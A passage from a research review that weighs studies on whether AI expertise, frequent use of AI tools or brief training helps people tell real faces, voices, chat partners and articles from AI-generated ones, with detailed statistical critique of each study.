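Hulzebosch and colleagues did not compare the cues that the two groups named, so we don't know what the AI group looked at. In the whole sample, 40.1% of participants said that blur had influenced their decisions, 27.4% mentioned artefacts and 26.6% the background. Fewer mentioned hair or teeth. Knowing about StyleGAN's droplet-shaped artefacts would have helped little, because the researchers had removed pictures with large blobs.

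The AI group's score is also limited as evidence about developers because the group included students. Hulzebosch and colleagues used five levels of experience and merged the top two, one for people who had studied AI and one for those with professional experience or a PhD. A student therefore counted the same as an engineer who trained GANs for a living. Without a separate score for the professionals, readers can't tell whether they did much better than the students, which would make the case for developer expertise stronger than the average suggests. If they did no better, a modest familiarity with the field was probably enough.

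### Smaller differences on newer images

Later image studies have mostly examined user expertise, and the effects look weaker. Kim and Kim asked participants how often they encountered AI. The correlation between this exposure and accuracy was 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Accuracy declined with age, but younger people's greater exposure to AI accounted for only about 5% of that decline in the phone group and no reliable part of it in the computer group. The median score was 90%, so many participants had little room to do better, which may have hidden part of any benefit from experience.

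The results of a small eye-tracking experiment are consistent with the 2019 survey. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces*, Huang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2024) showed each of 20 people 360 faces on a television screen. Half were photographs and half were generated by StyleGAN3. Average accuracy was 76.8%, and individuals ranged from 64% to 95%. Afterwards, participants rated their experience with generative AI from 0 to 5. Those with higher ratings tended to be more accurate, but knowledge of image quality had no clear relationship with accuracy.

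Twenty people spread over six levels of experience are too few to support much of a conclusion. With 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Huang and colleagues report no test. Participants also saw their accuracy so far at the halfway point, and someone who saw a score of 90% might well feel more expert when filling in the questionnaire. The paper also reports overall accuracy inconsistently, as 76.8% in one place and 79.5% in another.

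Eye tracking could show whether experienced people look in different places, which would be better evidence of how expertise works than their scores, but Huang and colleagues analysed gaze only for the group as a whole. Participants made more fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) when they went on to answer "fake". The images they examined most thoroughly were real photographs that they wrongly called fake, and they spent the least time on the fakes they caught. This suggests that many of the fakes had obvious faults, and that long scrutiny often turned up something suspicious in a genuine picture.

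*Human vs. AI* tested 200 people and included a question about making AI images. Each participant judged 60 pictures, 20 of them photographs and 40 made by two image generators. About four in ten participants had used an image generator more than once, and they tended to identify AI images better than the rest. The scores of people who made AI images "sometimes" and "regularly" overlapped almost completely, so any benefit from experience seems to come from the first few sessions.

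The choice of score makes that trend hard to interpret. The researchers used F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of a person's "AI" answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Because two-thirds of the pictures were AI-made, a participant who answered "AI" every time would have a precision of 0.67, a hit rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. The average F1 was 0.86. The average participant had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 2.1 and a criterion (c) of +0.2. If participants answered "AI" more readily, moving c to −0.2, F1 would rise to about 0.90 with no change in d'. People who make AI images may separate the two kinds of picture better, or they may just be readier to answer "AI". The paper gives no false alarm rates by experience and no significance test for the trend. It also cites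 two earlier experiments, by Cooke and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, that found no statistically significant benefit from experience with AI-generated content.

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors without people. Half were real and half came from five image generators. The 62 participants with experience of AI image tools got 32.4 right on average (65%), and the 42 without it got 30.9 (62%). In a statistical model that also accounted for age, education and the difficulty of each image, tool use had no clear effect, while accuracy fell with age.

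The data show no clear effect, but they are compatible with a small benefit from using image tools. The published spread of scores implies a rough 95% interval of about zero to six points for the unadjusted difference, which is not compatible with a gap like the one in 2019. Accuracy depended far more on which generator made the image than on who judged it. Participants recognised 87% of the images from a generator called Kolors but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

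Högemann and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches the share of answers they get right. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 for every image. The Brier score is the average squared gap between that rating, divided by 100, and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a person who rated every answer at 50 would score 0.25. People with experience of AI image tools scored 0.280, and people without it scored 0.228. Those who never used AI tools of any kind had the best score, 0.207, though there were only 14 of them. The exact values are hard to interpret because the scale ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", so a rating of 0 may have meant a pure guess rather than certainty of being wrong. Still, the tool users were at most slightly more accurate and their confidence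 was a worse guide to when they were right, which is worrying for anyone choosing a person to check images.

Two explanations could reconcile these weak effects with the 2019 survey. The first is that AI images have become familiar to most people, so additional exposure may make less difference. In early 2019 few people outside AI had looked closely at a generated portrait, whereas 83% of the participants in *Human vs. AI* saw AI images sometimes or regularly in daily life. The second is that the studies measured different kinds of experience. Hulzebosch and colleagues asked about AI study and work, while the later researchers mostly asked about seeing AI images or using AI tools. Technical education might improve detection even if writing prompts does not. Deciding between these explanations would require a study that asks the same people about both kinds of experience and tests them on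 current images.

### Voices

The evidence on voices comes from two runs of an online game in which players rated their own IT skill. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) played each participant one clip at a time, either a genuine recording or the output of one of 13 speech systems. After answering, the player saw the correct answer and the result from an automatic detector. The analysis covers 14,912 rounds by 472 people who each played at least ten.

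Players rated their IT experience from 1 (little knowledge) to 5 (expert knowledge); 111 people chose 5 and 32 chose 1. Müller and colleagues found no correlation between the rating and accuracy. They summarise this as IT professionals having no advantage, but that goes beyond the data because they did not ask about players' professions.

Practice within the game made a much clearer difference. Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% after that and stayed there. Native English speakers did slightly better than others on the English clips, and older players did worse. Müller and colleagues suggest that high-frequency hearing loss may contribute to the decline with age.

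When Müller and Choong repeated the game for their 2026 paper, 1,768 players judged clips from 138 speech systems. People who rated their IT skill from 1 to 4 had indistinguishable median scores of about 67%. Those who chose 5 scored about 4 points higher, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The self-described experts' four-point lead matches what players gained from a short period of practice. Accuracy was 67.0% in people's first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. If the experts played more rounds, practice could account for part of their lead. Outsiders can't check this, because the published dataset omits the skill ratings to protect players' privacy. The paper also doesn't split the experts' accuracy into real and fake clips, so they may have differed from other players in sensitivity, criterion or both.

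The self-described experts of 2026 were roughly as good at the new game as the average player had been at the old one in 2021. Players' overall accuracy had fallen from 72.8% to 68.7%, and their d' from about 1.2 to 0.9, mainly because they misjudged more of the real recordings. The median expert in 2026 was right 72% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.2 for an unbiased listener.

Differences between the two studies, rather than better fakes, may explain part of the decline. The genuine recordings in 2026 came from different collections. Players also had less practice, averaging 20 rounds each instead of 32, partly because Müller and Choong included anyone who had played five rounds, while the earlier analysis required ten. But the newer speech systems probably contributed too, since players caught 75.4% of clips from an older family of systems and only 61.3% of those from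 commercial services.

Technical knowledge of synthetic speech may be more useful for building detection software than for listening. Müller and Choong's detector classified 94.5% of the 2026 clips correctly, over 20 percentage points more than the players or even the self-described experts. The 2021 experiment gives reason to be cautious about such figures. One detector reached 95% on that game's clips partly because genuine recordings tended to contain silence at the start and end, while many fakes did not. After Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence, a different detector performed about as well as the human players and had trouble with many of the same systems. Finding that shortcut took expertise in speech technology, specifically in analysing data, which a person listening to a phone call has no chance to use.

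### Conversation

Conversation should give people who understand language models their best chance of detecting one because, unlike someone judging a picture, they can choose what to ask. For example, someone who knows that a language model has no clock can ask what time it is.

For *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online game in which an interrogator exchanged text messages with a hidden partner for up to five minutes, then decided whether the partner was human. The partner was either another player or a program, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to pose as a person. After their first game, players could fill in a questionnaire that asked how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. In 1,405 games, neither answer predicted how accurately they identified their partners, and neither did age, gender or education.

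Jones and Bergen offered two explanations. They had instructed GPT-4 to avoid the usual signs of a chatbot, such as politeness, long answers and perfect spelling. People who knew ChatGPT well may have looked for those signs and, not finding them, concluded that their partner was human. Nearly all the players may also have known a lot about language models, in which case differences in knowledge could not explain much. Jones and Bergen had recruited them through their own social media posts, which probably attracted many young men with postgraduate degrees and an interest in these models.

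A 2024 revision of the paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reversed the finding. It covered 4,730 games by a larger group of players, and those who knew more about language models were more accurate (z = 2.59, p = 0.012). Frequent chatbot use still made no significant difference. This is one of the few results here that separate knowledge of language models from use of them.

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that the first sample was too small to detect a small benefit from knowledge. The z value measures how far a result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, and for an effect of constant size it grows with the square root of the number of observations. The revised analysis had 3.4 times as many games, so z should have been about 1.8 times as large. An effect that produces a z of 2.59 in the larger sample would therefore have produced about 1.4 in the smaller one,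 which corresponds to a p value of 0.16. This is consistent with the first version, which reports only that every p value exceeded 0.15.

The benefit is probably small. As a rough estimate, if half the games had involved knowledgeable interrogators, a z of 2.59 would correspond to a difference in accuracy of slightly under four percentage points, close to the advantage of self-described IT experts in the 2026 voice game. This estimate treats every game as independent, though many people played more than once.

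The evidence for even this small effect is not very secure. Jones and Bergen tested at least five characteristics of the players. With five tests, a common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.01, which the p-value of 0.012 narrowly misses. The revised analysis also seems to include the earlier games, so it is not an independent replication. Several programs have the same number of games in both versions, such as one built on GPT-3.5, which has 21 in each.

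How players were paired with programs may also have distorted the result. The most convincing version of GPT-4, which Jones and Bergen nicknamed Dragon, passed as human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for real people. Of Dragon's 855 games, 709 were the interrogator's first, so newcomers faced the hardest opponent far more often than regular players did. The revised paper reports that people became more accurate as they played more games (z = 7.4), whereas the first version reported no sign of this (z = 0.2). Easier opponents for experienced players might explain a jump of that size, which a larger sample can't plausibly do. Jones and Bergen do not mention adjusting for the opponent in that analysis.

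The same imbalance could have inflated the apparent benefit of knowing about language models. Early players finished many of their games before Dragon was available. If they came mainly from the researchers' own online circle, they probably also knew more about language models than later players. The higher accuracy of knowledgeable players would then partly reflect weaker opponents. Comparing more and less knowledgeable people against the same program would show whether knowledge itself helps.

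The interrogators' questions give some idea of how knowledge might help. In the first version, questions about the time or current events were among the more successful. The instructions gave GPT-4 the time in UTC, but it often made mistakes converting it to local time. Writing in a language other than English worked best, presumably because few human strangers would reply fluently in, say, Hungarian. A developer might think of both tactics, but so might anyone with a little experience of chatbots. Most interrogators used neither, and the most common approach was small talk.

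Beliefs about AI could also mislead people. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and often turns the user's own words into a question. In the first version of their study, ELIZA passed as human in 27% of games, more often than any program built on GPT-3.5. Some interrogators decided it was an uncooperative person because they thought its replies were too bad to come from a modern AI, a mistake that depended on having some idea of what modern AI can do.

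### Why these questions say little about developers

None of these researchers tested a model's developers on its output or asked participants whether they had trained a generative model. The top category in the questions they did ask would include many people without developer expertise.

| Study | What participants reported | A possible top scorer who has never trained a generative model |
|---|---|---|
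| Hulzebosch and colleagues | AI study or work | A student of route-planning algorithms |
| Huang and colleagues | Experience with generative AI, from 0 to 5 | An illustrator who uses Midjourney every day |
| *Human vs. AI* | How often they saw and made AI images | A teenager who makes memes |
| Högemann and colleagues | Use of AI tools | An estate agent who edits listings with AI |
| Müller and colleagues; Müller and Choong | IT skill, from 1 to 5 | A database administrator |
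| Jones and Bergen | Knowledge of language models | A journalist who writes about AI |

Mixing a few developers with many other people can hide a large advantage. Suppose five of the 111 top-rated players in the 2021 voice game had built speech systems and were 20 percentage points better than everyone else. They would have raised their group's average by only 0.9 points, too little to notice. So the lack of a correlation with IT skill is good evidence that general computing knowledge doesn't help much, but we can learn almost nothing from it about people who build synthetic voices.

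The positive results are just as hard to interpret. Self-described experts' average lead of 4 points could mean that all of them were slightly better, or that a quarter of them were 16 points better and the rest no better. Only the second would justify seeking out a particular kind of specialist.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit a model's developers and some of its heaviest users, match the two groups for age, and show both the same mixture of the model's output, another model's output and human work. If individual scores varied as much as they did in the experiment by Högemann and colleagues, about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four points. Detecting a gap as large as the one in the 2019 survey would require far fewer people.

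## Experiments that teach people how fakes are made and what to look for

The AI specialists who did well on StyleGAN faces in 2019 may have been younger, more motivated or better practised than the people they outscored. Training experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which participants get the training. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a later difference in their scores is probably an effect of the training.

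Researchers can also use such experiments to separate two kinds of knowledge that developers have, by teaching one group how a model produces its fakes and another group which flaws to look for. If the first group improved more, that would be direct evidence that understanding the model helps.

### A tutorial and a simulation

Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, came closest to this comparison. They randomly assigned 237 US adults to three kinds of training:

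- 75 people read a tutorial about artefacts in accessories, skin and backgrounds, with enlarged examples.
- 72 people went through a simulated experience of generating faces.
- 90 people did both.

Every participant judged 32 faces before training, another 32 after the first training session and another 32 after the second. In each batch, half the faces were photographs, a quarter came from StyleGAN2 and a quarter came from StyleGAN3.

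Across all three groups, average accuracy was 58.0% before training, 65.3% after one session and 63.4% after two. The second session did not improve accuracy further, perhaps because people were getting tired. All three kinds of training helped, and the differences between them were small.

This is weak evidence that learning how fakes are made is about as useful as learning their flaws, because the simulation taught very little about how they are made. Eight times per session, participants pressed a button marked "Real Images" to see three photographs, then a button marked "Deepfake" to see a StyleGAN3 face that matched them in race and gender. The researchers had generated the faces beforehand. Anyone who took the demonstration literally would have thought that StyleGAN makes a face by combining three photographs, when it actually starts from random numbers and applies patterns learned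 from a large collection.

Participants in the simulation group pressed two buttons and could compare labelled photographs with labelled fakes, which is probably what helped them. Afterwards, 54% of them mentioned at least one of the flaws covered in the tutorial, although they had never seen the tutorial. They did not get a developer's experience of changing a model, training it again and seeing what improves or breaks, often for months. A better test of developer expertise would randomly assign students either to train a small image generator or to study the same number of labelled images without building anything.

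Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice alone could explain the gains. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to a training session or a coffee break halfway through a test. The coffee group's accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 68.3%, which makes practice a less likely explanation.

### Why the older generator's faces were harder

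The table shows the results for the two kinds of fake in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The figures for each generator and the d' values are derived from the published averages.

| Stage | Photographs correct | StyleGAN3 faces caught | StyleGAN2 faces caught | d' for StyleGAN3 | d' for StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 68% | 36% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| After one session | 59% | 84% | 59% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
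| After two sessions | 57% | 83% | 57% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

StyleGAN2's faces were much harder to detect than StyleGAN3's, even though StyleGAN2 is the older system. The gap was already 32 percentage points before anyone was trained, so it can't be mainly because the training used only StyleGAN3 examples.

The selection of images is a better explanation. The StyleGAN2 faces came from an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid and had no obvious artefacts. Chen and colleagues generated 5,000 StyleGAN3 faces, kept 510 that looked good at a general inspection, and drew the test images from those. They deliberately ignored details such as pupils, hair texture and the alignment of teeth, so participants could still find flaws there.

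Chen and colleagues conclude that the skills people learned on StyleGAN3 did not transfer well to StyleGAN2, since participants caught only about half of the StyleGAN2 faces overall. The gain in sensitivity is more encouraging, at between 0.4 and 0.5 in d', about the same as for StyleGAN3. Before training, participants called 36% of both the StyleGAN2 faces and the photographs fake. After one session, they called 59% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 41% of the photographs fake. However, the two generators belong to the same family and were trained on the same collection of photographs, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

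### Growing mistrust of genuine faces

Participants also became more likely to call a genuine face fake. Their criterion moved from about +0.15 before training to −0.17 after both sessions, from a slight bias towards "real" to a slight bias towards "AI". Their d' also improved, which means they got better at telling real faces from AI-generated ones.

The group that received only the artefact tutorial seems to have become the most suspicious. Between the first and second sessions, its accuracy on photographs fell from 59.1% to 54.0%, while the other groups lost about one point each. The change was clearest among participants who had scored above the median before training. Over the whole experiment, their accuracy on photographs fell from 75.8% to 53.7% with the tutorial alone, but by only 6 points with the simulation alone and 9 with both. People chosen for a high first score tend to do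 worse the next time because some of them were lucky, but that applies equally to all three groups.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, since the tutorial showed only fakes and the simulation also included photographs. The analysis by starting score was exploratory, and the tutorial group's overall loss of accuracy in the second session was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Still, a developer who mainly inspects a model's output could develop the same bias.

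In the experiment by Rehman and colleagues, training mostly made people more suspicious and improved their accuracy little, if at all. The training covered each part of the face, then common flaws in texture, symmetry, accessories and backgrounds. The trained group caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% for the coffee group, which did not get this training. But the trained group recognised only 63% of the photographs as genuine, compared with 78%. These rates imply a sensitivity (d') of about 1.15 with training and 1.0 without it. The criterion, for which lower values mean a greater readiness to call a face fake, differed far more, at −0.24 and +0.29. The trained group's overall accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher, which could have been due to chance.

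The benefit depended on the kind of fake. In the second half, trained participants caught 63% of the GAN faces, compared with 24% for untrained participants. Trained participants caught 95% of the faces from a diffusion model and untrained participants 93%, so training had little room to improve detection of these faces, and extra suspicion could only lower accuracy on real photographs. The second half contained just four faces of each kind, too few to say much about GANs and diffusion models in general.

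### Half an hour of training for intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tried to avoid creating this mistrust when they trained the 32 US intelligence analysts. In a 30-minute online presentation, an expert showed them 50 AI-made images, organised by the Northwestern team's five categories of flaws, and seven real images. The real images had faults too, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to teach the analysts that a fault doesn't prove an image is AI-made. The expert also warned against relying too much on any single cue.

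Analysts judged 40 images before the presentation and 40 after it. One group saw image set A first, and the other saw set B first. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute this mainly to real images, reporting a gain of 14 points on those and 4 on AI-made images. If so, the presentation made analysts more willing to trust genuine photographs, unlike the training in the other two experiments.

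The published results suggest a smaller gain, mainly on the fakes. The table shows each group's change in accuracy, taken from the coefficients of the published statistical model.

| Images | Change, set A first | Change, set B first | Difference between the changes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1 point | +10 points | 9 points | +5.5 points |
| Real | −4 points | +10 points | 14 points | +3 points |
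| AI-made | +6 points | +10 points | 4 points | +8 points |

The reported effects are the differences between the two groups' changes, but both groups received the training between their two sets of images. Subtracting one change from the other removes any benefit the groups shared and mostly leaves the effect of set B being harder than set A. Averaging the two changes cancels the difference in difficulty and leaves the effect of training and any effect of practice.

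The reported 39.8-point gain on portraits has the same problem, because it also comes from subtracting one group's change from the other's. The signal detection analysis by Kamali and colleagues averages over both orders and is consistent with the lower figures. Sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion moved towards "AI" by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The analysts got better at telling the two kinds of image apart without becoming noticeably worse on photographs, a better outcome than in the study by Rehman and colleagues.

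Kamali and colleagues also divided the analysts by experience into groups of roughly ten. Each gain is the change in one person's accuracy from before to after training, so the problem described above doesn't apply.

| Experience | Accuracy before training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No digital forensics | 62.7% | 9.2 points |
| Less than a year of forensics | 74.5% | 5.4 points |
| More than a year of forensics | 73.9% | 2.0 points |
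| Rare use of generative AI | 68.4% | 2.9 points |
| Occasional use | 73.0% | 6.0 points |
| Frequent or daily use | 72.4% | 7.2 points |

Analysts with some forensic experience initially scored about 11 points higher than those with none, but having more than a year of experience brought no further advantage. The half-hour presentation seems to have closed much of the gap. Part of this narrowing could be chance, since a group that scores unusually low on one test tends to score higher on the next.

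Frequent users of generative AI had little or no advantage before training but improved the most. Perhaps they had already seen many of the flaws and only needed someone to point them out. The confidence intervals overlap, though, and Kamali and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory. They did not ask whether any of the analysts had built a model.

The analysts' comments became somewhat more specific. Before training, a typical comment named a body part, such as "fingers". Afterwards, one analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

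### Five minutes on rendering flaws

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, benefit more than ordinary participants from training to spot fakes. The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces with a note on what was wrong in each, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. They then judged ten practice faces with feedback and looked at the flawed faces again.

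When participants judged one face at a time, d' was 0.02 for untrained super-recognisers and 0.74 for trained ones. For ordinary participants, it was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it. The gain was 0.71 for super-recognisers and 0.42 for ordinary participants, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant, so Gray and colleagues describe the benefit as similar in both groups. In a second experiment, in which people chose the fake from a pair, the gains were 0.39 and 0.23. It is reasonable to conclude that both groups benefit equally, but not certain, because super-recognisers gained more in both experiments.

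The negative starting value means ordinary people found the fakes more convincing than the photographs. Training corrected that error but raised them only to chance level, about where super-recognisers were without training. The faces had no glasses or hats, which are common places for flaws to appear.

Trained participants also spent nearly twice as long on each face, and among the ordinary participants who were trained, those who took longer tended to have a higher d'. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from looking more carefully rather than from what they had learned about teeth and hair. Gray and colleagues also recruited the trained and untrained participants separately instead of randomly assigning people from a single pool, so differences between the two samples may have contributed to the benefit.

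### Overall impressions in place of flaws

The largest improvement came from an experiment in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), which didn't teach people to look for flaws. It drew on earlier evidence that AI faces tend to be unusually average. A face generator learns what faces have in common, and its faces are often more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People can judge these qualities reliably, but they tend to mistake odd-looking faces for fakes.

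Dawel, Mah and colleagues describe the experiment in *People can learn to spot AI faces*. Forty-five participants rated around 100 faces on those six qualities. The researchers told them which faces were AI-made but not how AI and real faces differed on the qualities, so participants had to work out the pattern. In a test with new faces, they had to pick the one AI face out of three, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, and everyone improved. Under standard assumptions, that is a rise in d' from about 0.2 to a little over 1.6.

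Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the explanation by having another group take the test twice without training. They also report that confidence became a better guide to accuracy after training. A Canadian team then repeated the experiment. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that the Canadian participants' accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. That probably means percentage points, since a 30% relative increase from a similar starting level would be far smaller than the Australian result.

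It is less clear why the method worked so well. Participants rated the six qualities and also saw around 100 labelled faces, real and fake, so comparing them with people who only repeated the test can't show which part mattered. Showing people only labelled fakes may not be enough. In an experiment by Bray and colleagues, which Gray and colleagues describe, people trained this way scored about 60%, not significantly better than the 51% of an untrained group. Dawel and colleagues also included real faces, which may have made the difference, as they did for Chen and colleagues.

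The AI specialists' 2019 lead was about 0.9 in d'. Five minutes of tips was associated with a gain about half that size in ordinary participants, and an hour of rating faces produced a gain larger than the specialists' lead. The experiments used different images and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it makes earlier practice with labelled faces a plausible explanation for all of the specialists' advantage.

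### Listening for linguists' cues

Expert advice was less successful for voices. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) taught students five cues that two sociolinguists had selected after listening to 344 real and fake recordings. The cues were pitch, pauses, audible breaths, overall sound quality and the small burst of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Adding linguists' labels for these features had already made detection software more accurate.

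In a study by Bhalli and colleagues, six university classes received 15 to 20 minutes of training, while three others read an article about audio deepfakes. About 130 students took a 20-clip test beforehand and again a month afterwards. Accuracy rose by 1 percentage point in the trained classes, which could be chance, and by a statistically significant 4 points in the classes that read the article. The researchers tested each change separately, so this does not establish that the article worked better. The comparison is weaker still because whole classes, not individual students, received either the training or the article.

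The trained students answered "unsure" slightly less often. When they heard again the clips they had first been unsure about, they correctly identified 85% of the fakes but only about 20% of the real recordings. They seem to have mostly answered "fake" when in doubt. That does little harm to a score on a test where 16 of the 20 clips are fake, but it would be a poor habit for someone answering ordinary phone calls.

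A technical background made no visible difference to how much the training helped. Accuracy rose by 1 point among both the 75 trained computing students and the 17 trained students from other subjects. In the classes that read the article, the 21 computing students improved by 3 points and the eight others by 11, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion. Bhalli and colleagues report that students' subjects did not significantly predict their performance. Most of the computing students were in introductory courses, and few had likely built a speech model.

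The linguists' cues may have helped the software more than the students because software can measure every pause and consonant in a recording. A listener has to notice them in a clip of ten seconds or less while also following the words.

### Whether the gains last and carry over

Only Bhalli and colleagues tested people well after the training, and they found no reliable gain in accuracy. They did not test students right after it, so it is unclear whether the training wore off or never worked. Kamali and colleagues measured only the immediate effect. Dawel and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their training lasts, and the University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* leaves the same question about super-recognisers to future research. It would be unwise to assume a single session still helps six months later.

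There is also little evidence about newer generators. Kamali and colleagues trained and tested analysts on images from the same three systems, Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Five of the test images also appeared in the presentation, but excluding them did not weaken the result. Dawel and colleagues used only StyleGAN3. In ANU's announcement, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI faces.

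Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that AI faces look average because of the way generators learn. Averageness could therefore remain a useful cue for longer than a visible error such as a third front tooth. But a user can prompt for a crooked nose or an awkward expression, and a fraudster can pick the least average face from a batch.

Newer images also contain fewer clues. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. The analysts' presentation used images from 2024, when many fakes still had faults that a careful viewer could find. Training may still help with the newest images, but an organisation relying on it would need to update the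 examples and retest its staff whenever the generators change.

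## Frequent users of language models judging AI-written text

Some of the best scores in source detection belong to freelance editors and writers who use language models in their work. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such readers to judge 300 articles, half written by people and half by language models. Their majority answer was right for 299. The readers received no training for the task and no feedback on whether their answers were correct. Frequent use seems to have a far smaller effect on judging images or chat partners, so it matters how Russell and colleagues found these five people.

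### Five readers and 300 articles

The human-written articles were non-fiction pieces of up to about 1,000 words from eight American publications, such as National Geographic and The Wall Street Journal. For each one, Russell and colleagues gave a language model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length and asked it to write a matching article. Readers saw one article at a time, in random order and without its title, so they could not easily pair the two versions. They answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their answer in a paragraph.

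Each of the five rounds contained 30 genuine and 30 AI-written articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the first AI set and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. In the third round, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The fourth set came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they relied on and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook, a process they call humanising the text.

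The table gives each reader's hit rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
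| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Majority of five | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Four other readers, who did not use language models for writing or had barely used them, judged only the first round. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also called about 52% of the human-written ones AI-written. This gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.1, compared with about 3.3 from the frequent users' average rates in that round. Yet the four readers' average confidence was nearly as high, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

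Some readers did poorly on their own in the round with humanised articles. Reader 3 caught none of the humanised articles, and Reader 1 called nearly a quarter of the human-written ones AI-written. The majority vote still succeeded because the five readers seldom made the same mistake. It also produced no false alarms on 150 human-written articles, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2% on articles of this kind.

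### Which clues survived disguise

The readers mentioned vocabulary, such as the words "vibrant" and "crucial", in 53% of their explanations. They mentioned sentence structure, such as the habit of listing exactly three things, in 36%. Grammar, originality and quotations each came up in 22% to 25%, and clarity in about 20%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. People also can't always tell what influenced them, so the clues readers named most often may not be the ones that helped them most.

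The less experienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew worse conclusions from them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overused. They also thought flawless grammar suggested a human author, while the frequent users had learned that people make more mistakes than models do.

Paraphrasing did not hide the vocabulary typical of AI text. Readers mentioned it in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so it may well have reintroduced the words it tends to overuse. Humanising worked somewhat better, reducing mentions of vocabulary from 57% of correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles to 42% for humanised ones. But readers still noticed other signs, such as titles like "Dr." or "Prof." for nearly everyone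 quoted.

Some clues were useful for only one or two models. Only Reader 1 noticed the invented names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, while o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. Reader 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, had the lowest hit rate and the most false alarms in the Claude round.

Informal language misled Reader 3, who took o1-pro's frequent contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Reader 3 never mentioned formality in the Claude and paraphrased rounds, but mentioned it in 67% of explanations for o1-pro and 83% for the humanised round. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem among people who read a description of a text before judging it. When the description called the text "colloquial" or "emotional", they tended to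 judge it human-written, which lowered their accuracy on AI-written texts.

Even with the guidebook and a request to explain its answers, GPT-4o was worse than the five readers at detecting AI text. It caught 78% of the AI articles overall but only 3% of the humanised ones. Either the readers knew more than they had written down, or GPT-4o applied the guidebook badly.

### How the readers qualified

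Russell and colleagues selected their experts partly by their scores, so the recruitment doesn't support the broad claim suggested by the paper's title, that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are generally good at detecting AI-written text.
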